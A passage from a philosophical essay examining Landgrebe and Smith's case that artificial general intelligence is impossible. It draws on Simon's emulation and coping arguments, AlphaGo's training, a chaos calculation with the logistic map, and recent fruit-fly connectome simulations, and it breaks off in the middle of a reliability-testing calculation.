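The left side is the lift, which depends on the density of the air $\rho$, the speed $v$, the wing area $S$ and a coefficient $C_L$ for the wing's shape and angle. The right side is the weight. A five-kilogram goose needs about 49 newtons of lift, averaged over its wingbeats, and a one-tonne aeroplane needs about 9,800. Both are measured in the same unit, and nobody has to decide whether the aeroplane's lift is really lift. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested some 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They had no theory of feathers, but they knew what they were trying to increase and could compare the wings by measuring the forces on them.

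There is no such unit for intelligence. If a machine does well at many tasks and badly at others, people may disagree about whether it has what humans have, and Robert French later built a thought experiment about seagulls on this worry. Aeroplanes can't perch in trees, but hardly anyone concludes that they don't fly, because it was fairly clear what people wanted flight for. Landgrebe and Smith's coping branch supplies such a purpose for intelligence. If one could measure how well a machine copes with human problems, Fredkin's analogy would apply quite well. If a machine must instead have an intelligence equivalent to ours in some further sense, the analogy leaves open whether a different mechanism could provide it.

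### How an optimiser finds a process

The Wrights measured each wing and kept what worked. Machine learning automates a similar search, which gives a more specific reason to doubt A2.

Consider AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Strong players often can't say why a move is good, so programmers couldn't simply write down what such players know. DeepMind's engineers used a neural network that takes in a position and puts out a probability for each possible move. The probabilities depend on millions of adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. The engineers then needed a measure of success, and Go provides one. Count a win as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the average result when the network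 plays with the settings $\theta$. In its simplest form, a training step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla J$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises the average result fastest, which the computer estimates from sample games, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. After very many steps the network plays well. (The full program also searched ahead through possible continuations.)

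The engineers specified the form of the network, the measure of success and the procedure for improving it, but not how to play well. The procedure found settings that play well, although nobody had modelled in advance either the resulting process or the one in a human player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a mathematical model too, but training produces this model. It is not a model of the brain, so the impossibility of modelling brains does not prevent it. Landgrebe insists in the Dormehl interview that artificial neural networks have nothing to do with how the brain works. If he is right, they achieve all their results without emulating the brain.

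DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. This training imitated only the players' behaviour, and even that turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017 the company trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, which beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

Landgrebe and Smith call AlphaGo a stunning achievement but think its method works only for a narrow set of problems. Go has fixed rules and a confined setting, and engineers prepared the material the program learned from. The software cannot find suitable material in the world by itself. They also would not call it intelligent. In the chapter on Harris, they follow the philosopher Max Scheler in defining intelligence as the ability to adapt suddenly and appropriately to new situations, without training or repeated trial and error.

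Part of this answer is convincing. Training needs a score to maximise and an easy way to experiment, and Go offers both. A computer can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can let a machine learn to raise children by making mistakes with millions of them, and people wouldn't agree on how to score the results. So the argument from optimisation has the same weak point as the analogy with flight.

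The appeal to novelty is less clear. There are about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions in Go, so after the opening AlphaGo usually faces a position that has never occurred. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situation, such as a sudden change in the rules, which AlphaGo would probably handle badly. This is a real limitation on the coping branch, since rules do change in life. The ban on training, however, concerns how an ability came about, and a machine that dealt well with new kinds of problem would be just as useful if it had learned to do so through long training.

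The same chapter contains a concession that matters more than AlphaGo does. Landgrebe and Smith say machine translation succeeded because its inventors built a logic system that approximates some outputs of a complex system, human language, closely enough to be useful. So it is possible to match some of what a complex system does without a model of that system. They don't say how much of the output can be matched this way. To support A2, they would have to show that such approximations will always fall well short of general human competence, which doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can model the whole system.

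### Evolution as another route

Evolution produced human beings without a model of them, which poses a difficulty for the view that producing intelligence requires a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people can neither create an environment that mimics biological evolution nor emulate the hominids that evolved in it. They make this point about whether a machine could evolve a will, but it would also apply to intelligence.

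The reply is a reasonable warning about difficulty, since nobody knows which features of the natural environment mattered, and evolution had a very long time. But treating it as a proof of impossibility assumes that artificial evolution would have to repeat natural evolution, including something like hominids. This is A2 applied to the brain's history instead of the brain.

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept that nobody can engineer an emulation of the brain but deny that this rules out a machine with human-level intelligence. They imagine a civilisation of inorganic beings who manufacture simple, self-copying cells. Some of the cells drift to Earth in frozen matter and evolve into us. Schulz and Hastings propose that a machine is an artefact or something that evolved from one, so in this story human beings are machines with human-level intelligence. They call the story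 highly improbable but maintain that their argument only needs it to be possible. They make the same argument about artefacts that people might one day build and leave to evolve.

The story is evidence against the claim that nothing artificial could lead to intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that no computer program will be intelligent, and many readers will feel that Schulz and Hastings have changed the subject by calling the remote descendants of engineered bacteria machines. Their other example is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which researchers grew about 800,000 human nerve cells in a dish and used feedback to get them to play the video game Pong. The researchers had no predictive model of the culture, but they did start with cells that evolution had already made.

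### Whether intelligence needs a complex system

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, considers what Landgrebe and Smith might argue if they gave up strict emulation. They could say that the brain's complexity must have something to do with its success, so a machine would need the seven properties of complex systems to match it. Simon finds this worth considering but not obvious, because the goal is to reproduce a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human being.

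He adds that digital systems may have the properties anyway. During training, a neural network's parameters keep changing, the process can get stuck in one region of the possible settings (a form of non-ergodicity), and small differences can lead to different results. He also mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off and produce intricate patterns. The training example seems fairly convincing. It is harder to see what would count as an overlay of several physical forces in the Game of Life, and Landgrebe and Smith could object that both examples run on a computer, which they class as a logic system.

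But Simon's first point doesn't depend on these examples. Landgrebe and Smith introduced the seven properties to explain why some systems are hard to model. Weather also has these properties but isn't intelligent. If they are necessary for intelligence, it must be for some reason other than the difficulty of modelling systems that have them.

Krinkin (2024), in *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence*, is the reviewer most willing to accept that AGI is impossible. He argues that intelligence exists only in a system that includes a mind, a body and an environment. An artificial agent would therefore have to share the human environment, which he takes to mean being alive, or else have a model of the whole universe. Since present technology can't create life and such a model is physically impossible, he recommends hybrids of people and machines instead. His step from sharing an environment to being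 alive is weak. A delivery robot isn't alive, but it shares the pavement with pedestrians, and it can sense the pavement instead of modelling the universe. Even if Krinkin were right that intelligence needs a body, it wouldn't follow that it needs an emulation of the human brain.

Landgrebe and Smith argue against particular alternatives, but A2 rules out every alternative. For this broader claim, they rely mostly on the assumption that whatever matches human intelligence must reproduce the kind of system that has it. The assumption could still be true. If every other approach stalled far below human competence, A2 would be a plausible explanation. But A2 would then rest on the record of what people had tried, and C would no longer have the standing of a law like the one against perpetual motion.

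## How exact an emulation would have to be

Suppose that A2 is true after all, and building an AGI requires emulating the human neurocognitive system. According to B1, emulation requires a mathematical model that makes the system's behaviour predictable. But predictability comes in degrees. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's rain fairly well and next month's hardly at all. Whether B2 rules out the model that an AGI needs therefore depends on how well that model has to predict the system's behaviour.

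### The dispute over perfection

Rapaport thinks the argument works only if the emulation has to be perfect, and he denies that perfection is necessary. People act on incomplete models of the world. They miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, and a machine that did the same might still be within the human range. He also suggests that incompleteness is an advantage, because a creature that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He takes an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in her balloon.

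Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument uses no premise about perfection. They attribute the idea to Rapaport's own fascination with the word, which they count 33 times in his essay in one form or another. They argue that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and that it cannot describe even a foraging parrot mastering a new situation. They conclude that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

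They are right that their definition tolerates harmless errors, although Rapaport writes that "adequate" means "perfect" for them. For example, a tide table that is off by five minutes is adequate for someone planning a walk on the beach.

But Rapaport also quotes passages in which they demand far more. On page 159 of the book, they call inexact predictions "insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments. When discussing self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. On page 198, they write that even an approximation of a complex system is bound to fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality".

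These passages can be reconciled with the definition, which leaves the requirements open. If an AGI has to meet requirements so strict that only a nearly exact model will do, the need for near-perfection follows from the requirements, and Landgrebe and Smith can truthfully say that it was never a premise. But then they have to defend the requirements, which is difficult because under their definition of AGI a machine has to cope only about as well as people do. Nobody can prove mathematically that a human driver is safe, so coping with traffic as well as people do can't require such a proof.

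The phrase "at any level of exactness" goes too far in the other direction. Landgrebe and Smith had already granted that a machine can partially emulate the mind, and they still accept that engineers can approximate some processes of complex systems. They presumably mean that no level of exactness we could achieve would be enough for intelligence. That may be true, but it is again a claim about what intelligence requires.

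Part of the exchange is about turbulence, which the book presents as one of the simplest kinds of complex system. Rapaport asks what it has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the blood vessels that supply the neurons are full of it, and that the electric currents in the brain have some of its characteristics. For the smallest vessels, at least, this is doubtful. Whether the flow in a tube is turbulent depends largely on its Reynolds number,

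$$Re = \frac{\rho v d}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the fluid, $v$ its speed, $d$ the width of the tube and $\mu$ the viscosity. Blood moves at about a millimetre per second through a capillary some eight micrometres wide, which gives a Reynolds number of about 0.002. Turbulence in a straight pipe usually takes about 2,000. Flow in the large arteries comes much closer to that, but even there it isn't obvious that anyone's thoughts depend on the exact pattern of the eddies. Rapaport quotes a correspondent, William Jacobs, who makes a similar point about the water moving in a glass. An engineer never has a perfect model of it, so she asks how much accuracy the job requires.

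Landgrebe and Smith have one short argument that would rule out adequate models of complex systems altogether. They argue that a running program is a process in a computer, and a computer is a logic system, so the program can only model a logic system. Simon replies in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that this confuses a mock-up with a mathematical model. A mock-up of a ship has to be something like a ship, but a mathematical model needn't resemble what it describes, so a weather program can model the weather even though it is a process in a computer.

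Simon considers whether the argument could be saved by a stricter definition, on which a model is adequate only if it predicts what a system will do without running through the whole process. Complex systems might then have no adequate models, but neither would some computer programs, such as the Game of Life, which have to be run to find out what happens. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some aspects of a complex system's output. They compare the programs to Penrose tiles, which form a pattern that never repeats even though the rules for laying them are simple. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the Game of Life is a complex system, but it doesn't help the original argument, because an approximate model only has to get some aspects of the output right.

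### Simon's emulation argument

Simon sets out the case against emulation as an argument with four premises. In paraphrase and with new labels, it runs:

- **E1.** Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
- **E2.** Human brains are systems of this kind.
- **E3.** If brains have no such model, nobody can emulate them on a computer with the fidelity that whole brain emulation requires.
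- **E4.** If nobody can emulate them with that fidelity, brains are not computers.
- **E5.** Therefore brains are not computers.

Simon uses "brains are computers" to mean that a brain's computations explain its human-level intelligence. E5 is therefore a claim about people, but it bears on C, which is about machines. If computation explains our own intelligence, there is much less reason to think that a computer couldn't have it.

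Simon grants E1 for the sake of argument, and E2 with some hesitation. In his review of the book, he points out that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is, and that it may instead operate near the boundary between order and chaos. His main objection is that "the fidelity that whole brain emulation requires" has two meanings, and that no single meaning makes both E3 and E4 true.

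At the token level, the aim is to copy one particular person so exactly that the copy always makes the choices she would make. E3 is plausible on this reading, because when she faces a hard choice with little to go on, a tiny difference in her brain might tip the decision, and perhaps no model could predict the result. But E4 is then false, because a program could have human-level intelligence without being a replica of anyone.

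Simon notes that nobody can copy the exact behaviour of an artificial neural network without knowing its exact parameters, since one slightly stronger connection could change a few critical decisions and, through them, everything that follows. The network is still carrying out a computation, so a system can be a computer even if token-level emulation of it fails.

At the type level, the aim is only to produce a representative example of human-level intelligence. E4 is more plausible on this reading, because if no computation could produce such an example, computation could hardly explain our own intelligence. This time Simon rejects E3. Meteorologists can't say exactly where a hurricane now at sea will make landfall, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, being unable to predict what a given brain will do doesn't prevent engineers from building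 something with the relevant general features.

I think "unsupported" describes E3 better than "false". Simon concedes that nobody has yet shown type-level emulation to be possible, and that it might still require adequate models of complex systems. But Landgrebe and Smith need E3 to be true, so his objection works if they haven't given a reason to believe it.

There is some evidence that they mean the token level. Rapaport quotes them as saying that one would have to understand how mind and body are related in individual human beings, not merely in general types. But that passage is about explaining consciousness and doesn't settle what an AGI would need. Their more recent demand for the quantum state of a brain's particles fits the token level better, since an exact starting state belongs to one brain at one moment.

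### One history and typical behaviour

A short calculation shows how prediction can fail at the token level and succeed at the type level. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply this rule again and again:

$$x \to 4x(1-x)$$

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Suppose a model of this system has exactly the right rule but a slightly wrong starting value, 0.3000001.

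| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1742 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.8772 |
| 21 | 0.2193 | 0.4310 |
| 22 | 0.6848 | 0.9810 |
| 23 | 0.8633 | 0.0747 |

For fifteen steps or so the model is very good, and by step 23 it is useless. To see why, write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta)$$

so each step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. An error of about one part in ten million needs roughly $\log_2 10^7 \approx 23$ doublings to become as large as the thing one is trying to predict. This is what it means for a model to deviate exponentially from reality. Greater precision helps surprisingly little. A computer that keeps sixteen decimal places loses the true history after about 53 steps.

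The model is much better at predicting how often $x$ is small. For almost every starting value, the angles spread out evenly in the long run. Since $x$ is below 0.1 when $\sin\theta$ is below $\sqrt{0.1}$, the share of the time that it spends there is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.205$$

Long runs from 0.3 and from 0.3000001 should each spend about 20% of their steps below 0.1, even though their values at any given step soon become unrelated. Some starting values are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged.

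This example proves nothing about brains, because its rule is simple, fully known and unchanging, and its long-run frequencies are stable. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a brain has any of these properties. If the frequencies kept shifting, a model could get the typical behaviour wrong as well.

"Typical behaviour" is also much easier to define for this equation than for a person. A program that said "yes" and "no" exactly as often as a particular person does, but at random moments, would match that person's statistics without making any sense. A type-level emulation of a mind would have to reproduce how people's responses depend on their situation, which is less demanding than predicting one person's life but far more demanding than matching how often people give each response.

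### Synthetic music

Simon thinks that an AGI might not even have to be typical of human beings. He compares it to popular music in the 1980s, when musicians began to use synthesizers and drum machines. One of these, the SP-1200, places its beats on a rather coarse grid, so it can't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. The Wu-Tang Clan still made music with it. Their records don't sound quite like a human drummer, but a sceptic who denied that they were music would have to explain why the difference in timing disqualifies them. Similarly, Simon argues, strictly human intelligence may be only one kind of human-level intelligence.

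Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss the music in their reply to Simon. They argue that a machine isn't a complex system just because its output resembles that of one, and that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or to silence a heckler with a witty remark. Simon can accept the first point, since he doesn't require the machine to be complex in their sense. The second would count against AGI if it were true, but it is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, which could be tested without asking how closely the machine resembled a brain.

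A better reply to the analogy is that the SP-1200 doesn't make music by itself. A producer chooses the sounds, listens to the result and throws most of it away, so perhaps the musicality is all hers. Landgrebe and Smith take this view of creative AI. They credit its output to the people who built it, much as Cologne Cathedral is the work of people. If they are right, the analogy shows that people can make real music with a crude instrument, but not that the instrument has any musical ability. The distinction between types and tokens still holds, because it doesn't depend on the drum machine analogy.

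### What partial brain models have achieved

Experiments can partly settle how much an emulation can leave out. In 2009 The New Atlantis criticised reports that a computer simulation had matched the brain of a cat. The simulation left out nearly everything below the level of the neuron, and nobody knew what difference this made. The errors might cancel out as noise, or they might build up until the simulation behaved very differently from the brain, as in the calculation above. Neuroscientists can now begin to find out which happens, at least in very small brains.

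Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation much as Rapaport does, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A language model trained on someone's diary would only be a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. They treat faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions fit the real brain, as a separate matter. This helps because Rapaport's "perfect" could refer to either the level of detail or the accuracy. A model might include every synapse and still predict badly, or predict well while omitting most of the brain's chemistry.

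Much of the evidence comes from the fruit fly, because researchers have its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome of the central brain into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage $v$ that follows the equation

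$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $g$ is the input from other neurons, which jumps whenever one of them fires and then dies away. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value of −52 millivolts, over a time set by $T$. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Real neurons differ in shape and chemistry, but those in the model are all alike, except that some excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. The team didn't train the model. They left one number free, the strength of a single synapse, and took the other physical values from earlier work.

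They then switched on the neurons that detect sugar and looked at a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron fired in every run. It fired in only one of 100 versions of the model with shuffled connection strengths. The team also checked the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did.

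Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because only 14 of the 106 types in the light experiment made flies extend the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right in 87% of those cases. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. One correct prediction is perhaps more impressive because it contradicted what researchers believed. They had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to weakly salty food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way.

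Some of the model's failures are informative too. Its neurons fire only when something drives them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect, and the model's predictions were wrong for a cell type that seems to work by releasing others from inhibition. They were also wrong for a neuron that probably communicates through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

More recent work has given such models a body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly's controller, whose architecture includes the connectome. When such a controller learns its task, it can be hard to tell how much of its success comes from the wiring rather than the training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem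 by keeping the neuron parameters of Shiu's model and training nothing. Their network has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs.

Before the researchers put the network into a body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria for success that they had written down in advance. Seven pathways passed and four failed. The other four worked only under special conditions or gave a result that the team couldn't fully interpret. One of these was the last step of the escape response, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre makes the fly jump. The connectome shows only 13 synapses from the giant fibre to the motor neuron for the jump, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and in the model the signal didn't get through. In a real fly the two cells also have a direct electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't record.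 When the researchers added a substitute for this connection by hand, the motor neuron fired.

In its simulated body, the network had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. Over 20 runs of the whole course, it reached 95% of them. A network in which each neuron had the same number of connections but shuffled partners reached 18%. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached only 2%, so it had been responding to the odours and not following a lucky route. The researchers did help the network in one respect, by writing the rules that turn nerve signals into steps, and the rule for turning draws on neurons deep in the brain as well as on the leg motor neurons. But the shuffled network had the same rules and did far worse.

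The model's internal activity was much less lifelike. An odour activated 68% of the neurons in a layer where Minnick and colleagues expected 5 to 10%, and two different odours produced almost the same pattern. To get a realistic response, the team had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. The necessary accuracy therefore varies by behaviour, much as Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of adequacy would suggest. Crude model neurons are enough to reproduce the response to sugar, but the escape jump needs a kind of connection that the wiring diagram omits.

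These are all successes at the type level. Each connectome comes from a single dead fly, and the researchers compared the models with what other flies do. Nobody tried to predict what the original fly would have done next. Landgrebe and Smith count every organism, including a fly, as a complex system, so the fly models are good evidence against "at any level of exactness" if that phrase is a claim about complex systems in general. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because extending a proboscis is close to a reflex and nothing in these experiments resembles a parrot solving a problem it has never met.

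A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the larger fly model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense reconstruction in mice covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing images of a whole human brain would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

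Mapping a brain's wiring may be easier than measuring how its neurons behave. Scientists can slice and photograph dead tissue without a time limit, but they can record activity only from a living brain, and no method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. For large brains, they may therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. This problem resembles Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can obtain the parameters, but a type-level model might need only typical values for each kind of cell. Researchers could learn those values from small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity.

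Nobody knows yet whether typical values would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, electrical connections between neurons, and supporting cells called glia among the things a faithful emulation might have to include. Some experts think it might also have to track individual molecules. Clusters of graphics processors can already run simulations of greatly simplified neurons at a scale approaching that of a human brain. But such a simulation tests only the hardware if nobody knows how to connect the neurons or what to leave out.

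## Coping with the world as the standard

The second branch of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI requires only that a machine cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. If they could show that no machine will manage even this, they could give up A2. Their conclusion would also be stronger, since it would rule out the more demanding standards too.

### Simon's coping argument

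Simon finds an argument of roughly this kind in their work, which he sets out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* Its first premise and its conclusion are the same as in his emulation argument:

- **F1.** Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
- **F2.** People cope.
- **F3.** If brains are computers, people cope if and only if they adequately and synoptically model some of these systems, namely the ones in their environment.
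- **F4.** Therefore brains are not computers.

F4 is also a claim about people, but the reasoning behind F3 applies to machines too. If a computer can cope with the world only by having adequate models of its surroundings, and no such models exist, then no computer will cope with the world.

Simon grants F1 again but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. It might mean doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the complex systems around her. She would know whether it was going to rain on her street at three o'clock a month from now, and she could beat the stock market whenever she liked. Nobody copes in this sense, so F2 is false on this reading. People pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't be sure of the weather. They lose their savings, offend their friends by accident and vote for con men. They rely on rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail badly.

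If coping means only what people actually manage, F2 is true but F3 loses its support, because a computer might manage that too. One of Simon's examples is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two balls spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they sink and reopen the valve. The governor copes with changes in the engine's load without predicting them.

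A simplified version shows why it doesn't need to. Let $x_t$ be the difference between the engine's speed and the desired speed at step $t$, and let $d_t$ be a disturbance somewhere between −1 and 1. Suppose the governor removes half of the existing difference at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + d_t$$

If $x$ starts at 0, it always stays between $-2$ and $2$, since half of 2 plus the largest disturbance, 1, is 2 again. This holds for any sequence of disturbances, including one with no pattern. The governor works only if the disturbances stay within limits and its corrections have a known effect, conditions that real situations don't always meet. But the example shows that dealing with an unpredictable system doesn't always require a model that predicts it.

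Simon also appeals to the universal approximation theorem, according to which a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it applies only to a fixed function on a fixed region, whereas the human world keeps changing. They are right about its limits. One could make the function more stable by including everything that has happened so far in the input, but then the input would grow without bound. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that a machine can learn to cope, but Simon only has to show that nobody has established F3.

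### The reply and what it concedes

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the coping argument isn't theirs. One reason they give is that F3 mentions an environmental niche. They think humans, unlike other animals, don't have one, because human intelligence can deal with any subject at any place or time. They seem to confuse what people can think about with what people can handle. For example, an economist may be able to think about any stock market in history and still lose money by investing.

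Still, the disavowal has some merit. Simon takes the argument from Landgrebe and Smith's *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), where they write about artefacts that would have to cope with an environment full of complex systems. They don't draw any conclusion there about what brains are from the fact that people cope with such an environment.

They reply to the dilemma itself, "Very well. We agree." They add that F1 and F3 are both false, but calling F1 false must be a slip, since their own case rests on it. Their rejection of F3 matters more, because it allows that a computer might cope without adequate models of the complex systems around it. They still believe, for other reasons, that the brain isn't a computer, but they can no longer argue that a machine will fail to cope simply because nobody can accurately model the weather, the economy or other people.

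In their recent essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but it is also true of the brain itself. An exact simulation of a competent adult's brain, with a suitable body, would presumably cope with the world about as well as she does and predict it no better. If that simulation would still fail to meet their standard, then the standard requires more than coping with the world.

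### An argument about machines

Their texts contain the materials for a better argument, which concerns machines directly and has no premise about brains. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith define an agent as an artefact that acts in an open environment on the basis of what it senses there. A self-driving car would be an agent, while a driverless train on a closed airport track is not. They borrow a modest standard of intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Bees meet this standard, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will. With human coping in place of Brooks's standard, the argument would be:

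- **P1.** To cope about as well as people do, a machine must deal with a world full of complex systems.
- **P2.** No data about the past behaviour of such systems are representative of their future behaviour, so training can't prepare a machine for them.
- **P3.** Engineers can build an artefact to do a job only if a mathematical model predicts that it will do the job, and nobody can have such a model for this one.
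- **P4.** Therefore no artefact will cope about as well as people do.

P1 is true, but people have made their world much simpler than it was naturally. They paint lines on roads, print timetables and fill in forms. Simon mentions this habit, which biologists call niche construction, as one way people avoid having to model complex systems. A machine that works among people benefits too, and driverless cars already rely on lane markings and traffic lights.

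### Unrepresentative data

P2 is central to the argument. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claim that one can sample a process only if its distribution belongs to a certain well-behaved family or if one can reliably estimate the distribution in some other way. Machine learning theory requires less. Its basic guarantees hold for any distribution, provided that the training cases and future cases are all drawn independently from it. Landgrebe and Smith deny that human life meets this condition, and they are surely right that some situations will be new.

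How much this matters depends on how often it happens and what it costs. Suppose that a share $q$ of the situations a machine meets are of a new kind. If it makes mistakes at rate $e_0$ in familiar situations and $e_1$ in new ones, its overall rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_0 + q\,e_1$$

Suppose 2% of situations are new, and a machine gets 3% of the familiar ones and all the new ones wrong. Its overall error rate is $0.98 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 1$, or about 4.9%. A person who gets 6% of both kinds wrong has a higher overall error rate, even though she handles new situations far better. So P2 can be true of a machine that has performance parity.

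The result changes if each mistake in a new situation does as much harm as twenty ordinary mistakes. The machine's average harm per situation is then about 0.43 and the person's about 0.08. A defender of P2 could reasonably say that life is more like this second case, because good judgement matters most in unprecedented emergencies. This would be a serious argument against AGI, but it relies on estimates of how common new situations are, how badly machines handle them and how much harm results, and these estimates don't follow from the mathematics of complex systems.

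People also cope without representative data about the future. A child learns from a few years in one town, a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what she will meet in later life. Landgrebe and Smith explain her success by saying that human beings evolved to cope with great variability. But natural selection worked on past environments, so her ancestors had no representative data about the future either. The lack of such data therefore can't by itself prevent anything from coping.

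Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something that lets organisms go beyond their data and that no machine could have. Rapaport asks whether this is supposed to be a mysterious vital power, but it isn't, since Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists. They would presumably answer that organisms cope because they are complex systems, which nobody can engineer. But complexity alone isn't enough, since the weather is also a complex system and doesn't cope with the world as organisms do. The argument was meant to do without A2, the assumption that a machine must reproduce the human system in order to match its performance. It relies on A2 again if the answer is that coping requires the particular kind of complexity that human beings have.

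### Acting on partial models

Training gives a machine a partial model at best, as Landgrebe and Smith allow in the case of LLMs. Rapaport argues that people have only partial models too, and couldn't act if they took in everything. He draws on *Limits of Correctness in Computers*, a 1985 paper by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who holds that every model picks out some features of the world and ignores the rest. A map of an underground railway, for example, is easier to use because it leaves out the distances between stations and the streets above them. Cantwell Smith thinks all thought and computation are partial in this way.

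Rapaport also quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who builds the same idea into his definition of intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this definition, an intelligent being normally lacks adequate models. Someone with a perfect model of everything and unlimited time to consult it would not need intelligence in Wang's sense.

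These points show that a machine doesn't need a complete model in order to cope, but not that any particular incomplete model is good enough. The underground map works because its designer knew what passengers could do without. A map without station names would be just as partial, but it wouldn't work. Rapaport recognises this when he asks how small the gap between a partial model and the world must be for a system to operate in the world. One can also accept that all thinking is partial and still doubt that machines will learn what to leave out. Cantwell Smith himself is not optimistic about AI, and the book by Landgrebe and Smith quotes his view that current approaches will produce formidable "reckoning" but not human judgement.

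In their recent essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial models are not enough, because intelligent behaviour requires the processes of the whole system to function, and even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs it. But a drunk person still has a complete brain, whose parts no longer work together properly. Taking a wheel off a car ruins it, yet a motorcycle works well on two. The effects of intoxication are therefore poor evidence about what a different system could do with fewer parts.

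### Predicting an artefact and testing it

According to P3, engineers need a model that predicts whether the machine will do its job. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith consider the objection that engineers often proceed by trial and error. They answer that wherever a device built this way works, a mathematical model of it exists or somebody could make one. For a neural network, the model is the network itself.

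This answer makes P3 much less of an obstacle, since the builders of any AI system then have a model they can run to find out what the system will do with a given input. But they can't deduce whether its output will be the right thing to do in the world, so they have to test it.

Landgrebe and Smith accept tests elsewhere, in their reply to Schulz and Hastings. They say that a machine must have a testing scheme but that the scheme need not be mathematical. They mention that nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow a vehicle by friction. Manufacturers still sell tyres. This is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's statement, in the same reply, that engineering an artefact to given requirements is possible only with a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.

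A test can support a conclusion about a system's reliability without predicting any single thing it will do. Suppose a machine gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this would be $(1-p)^n$. With 3,000 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%,

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

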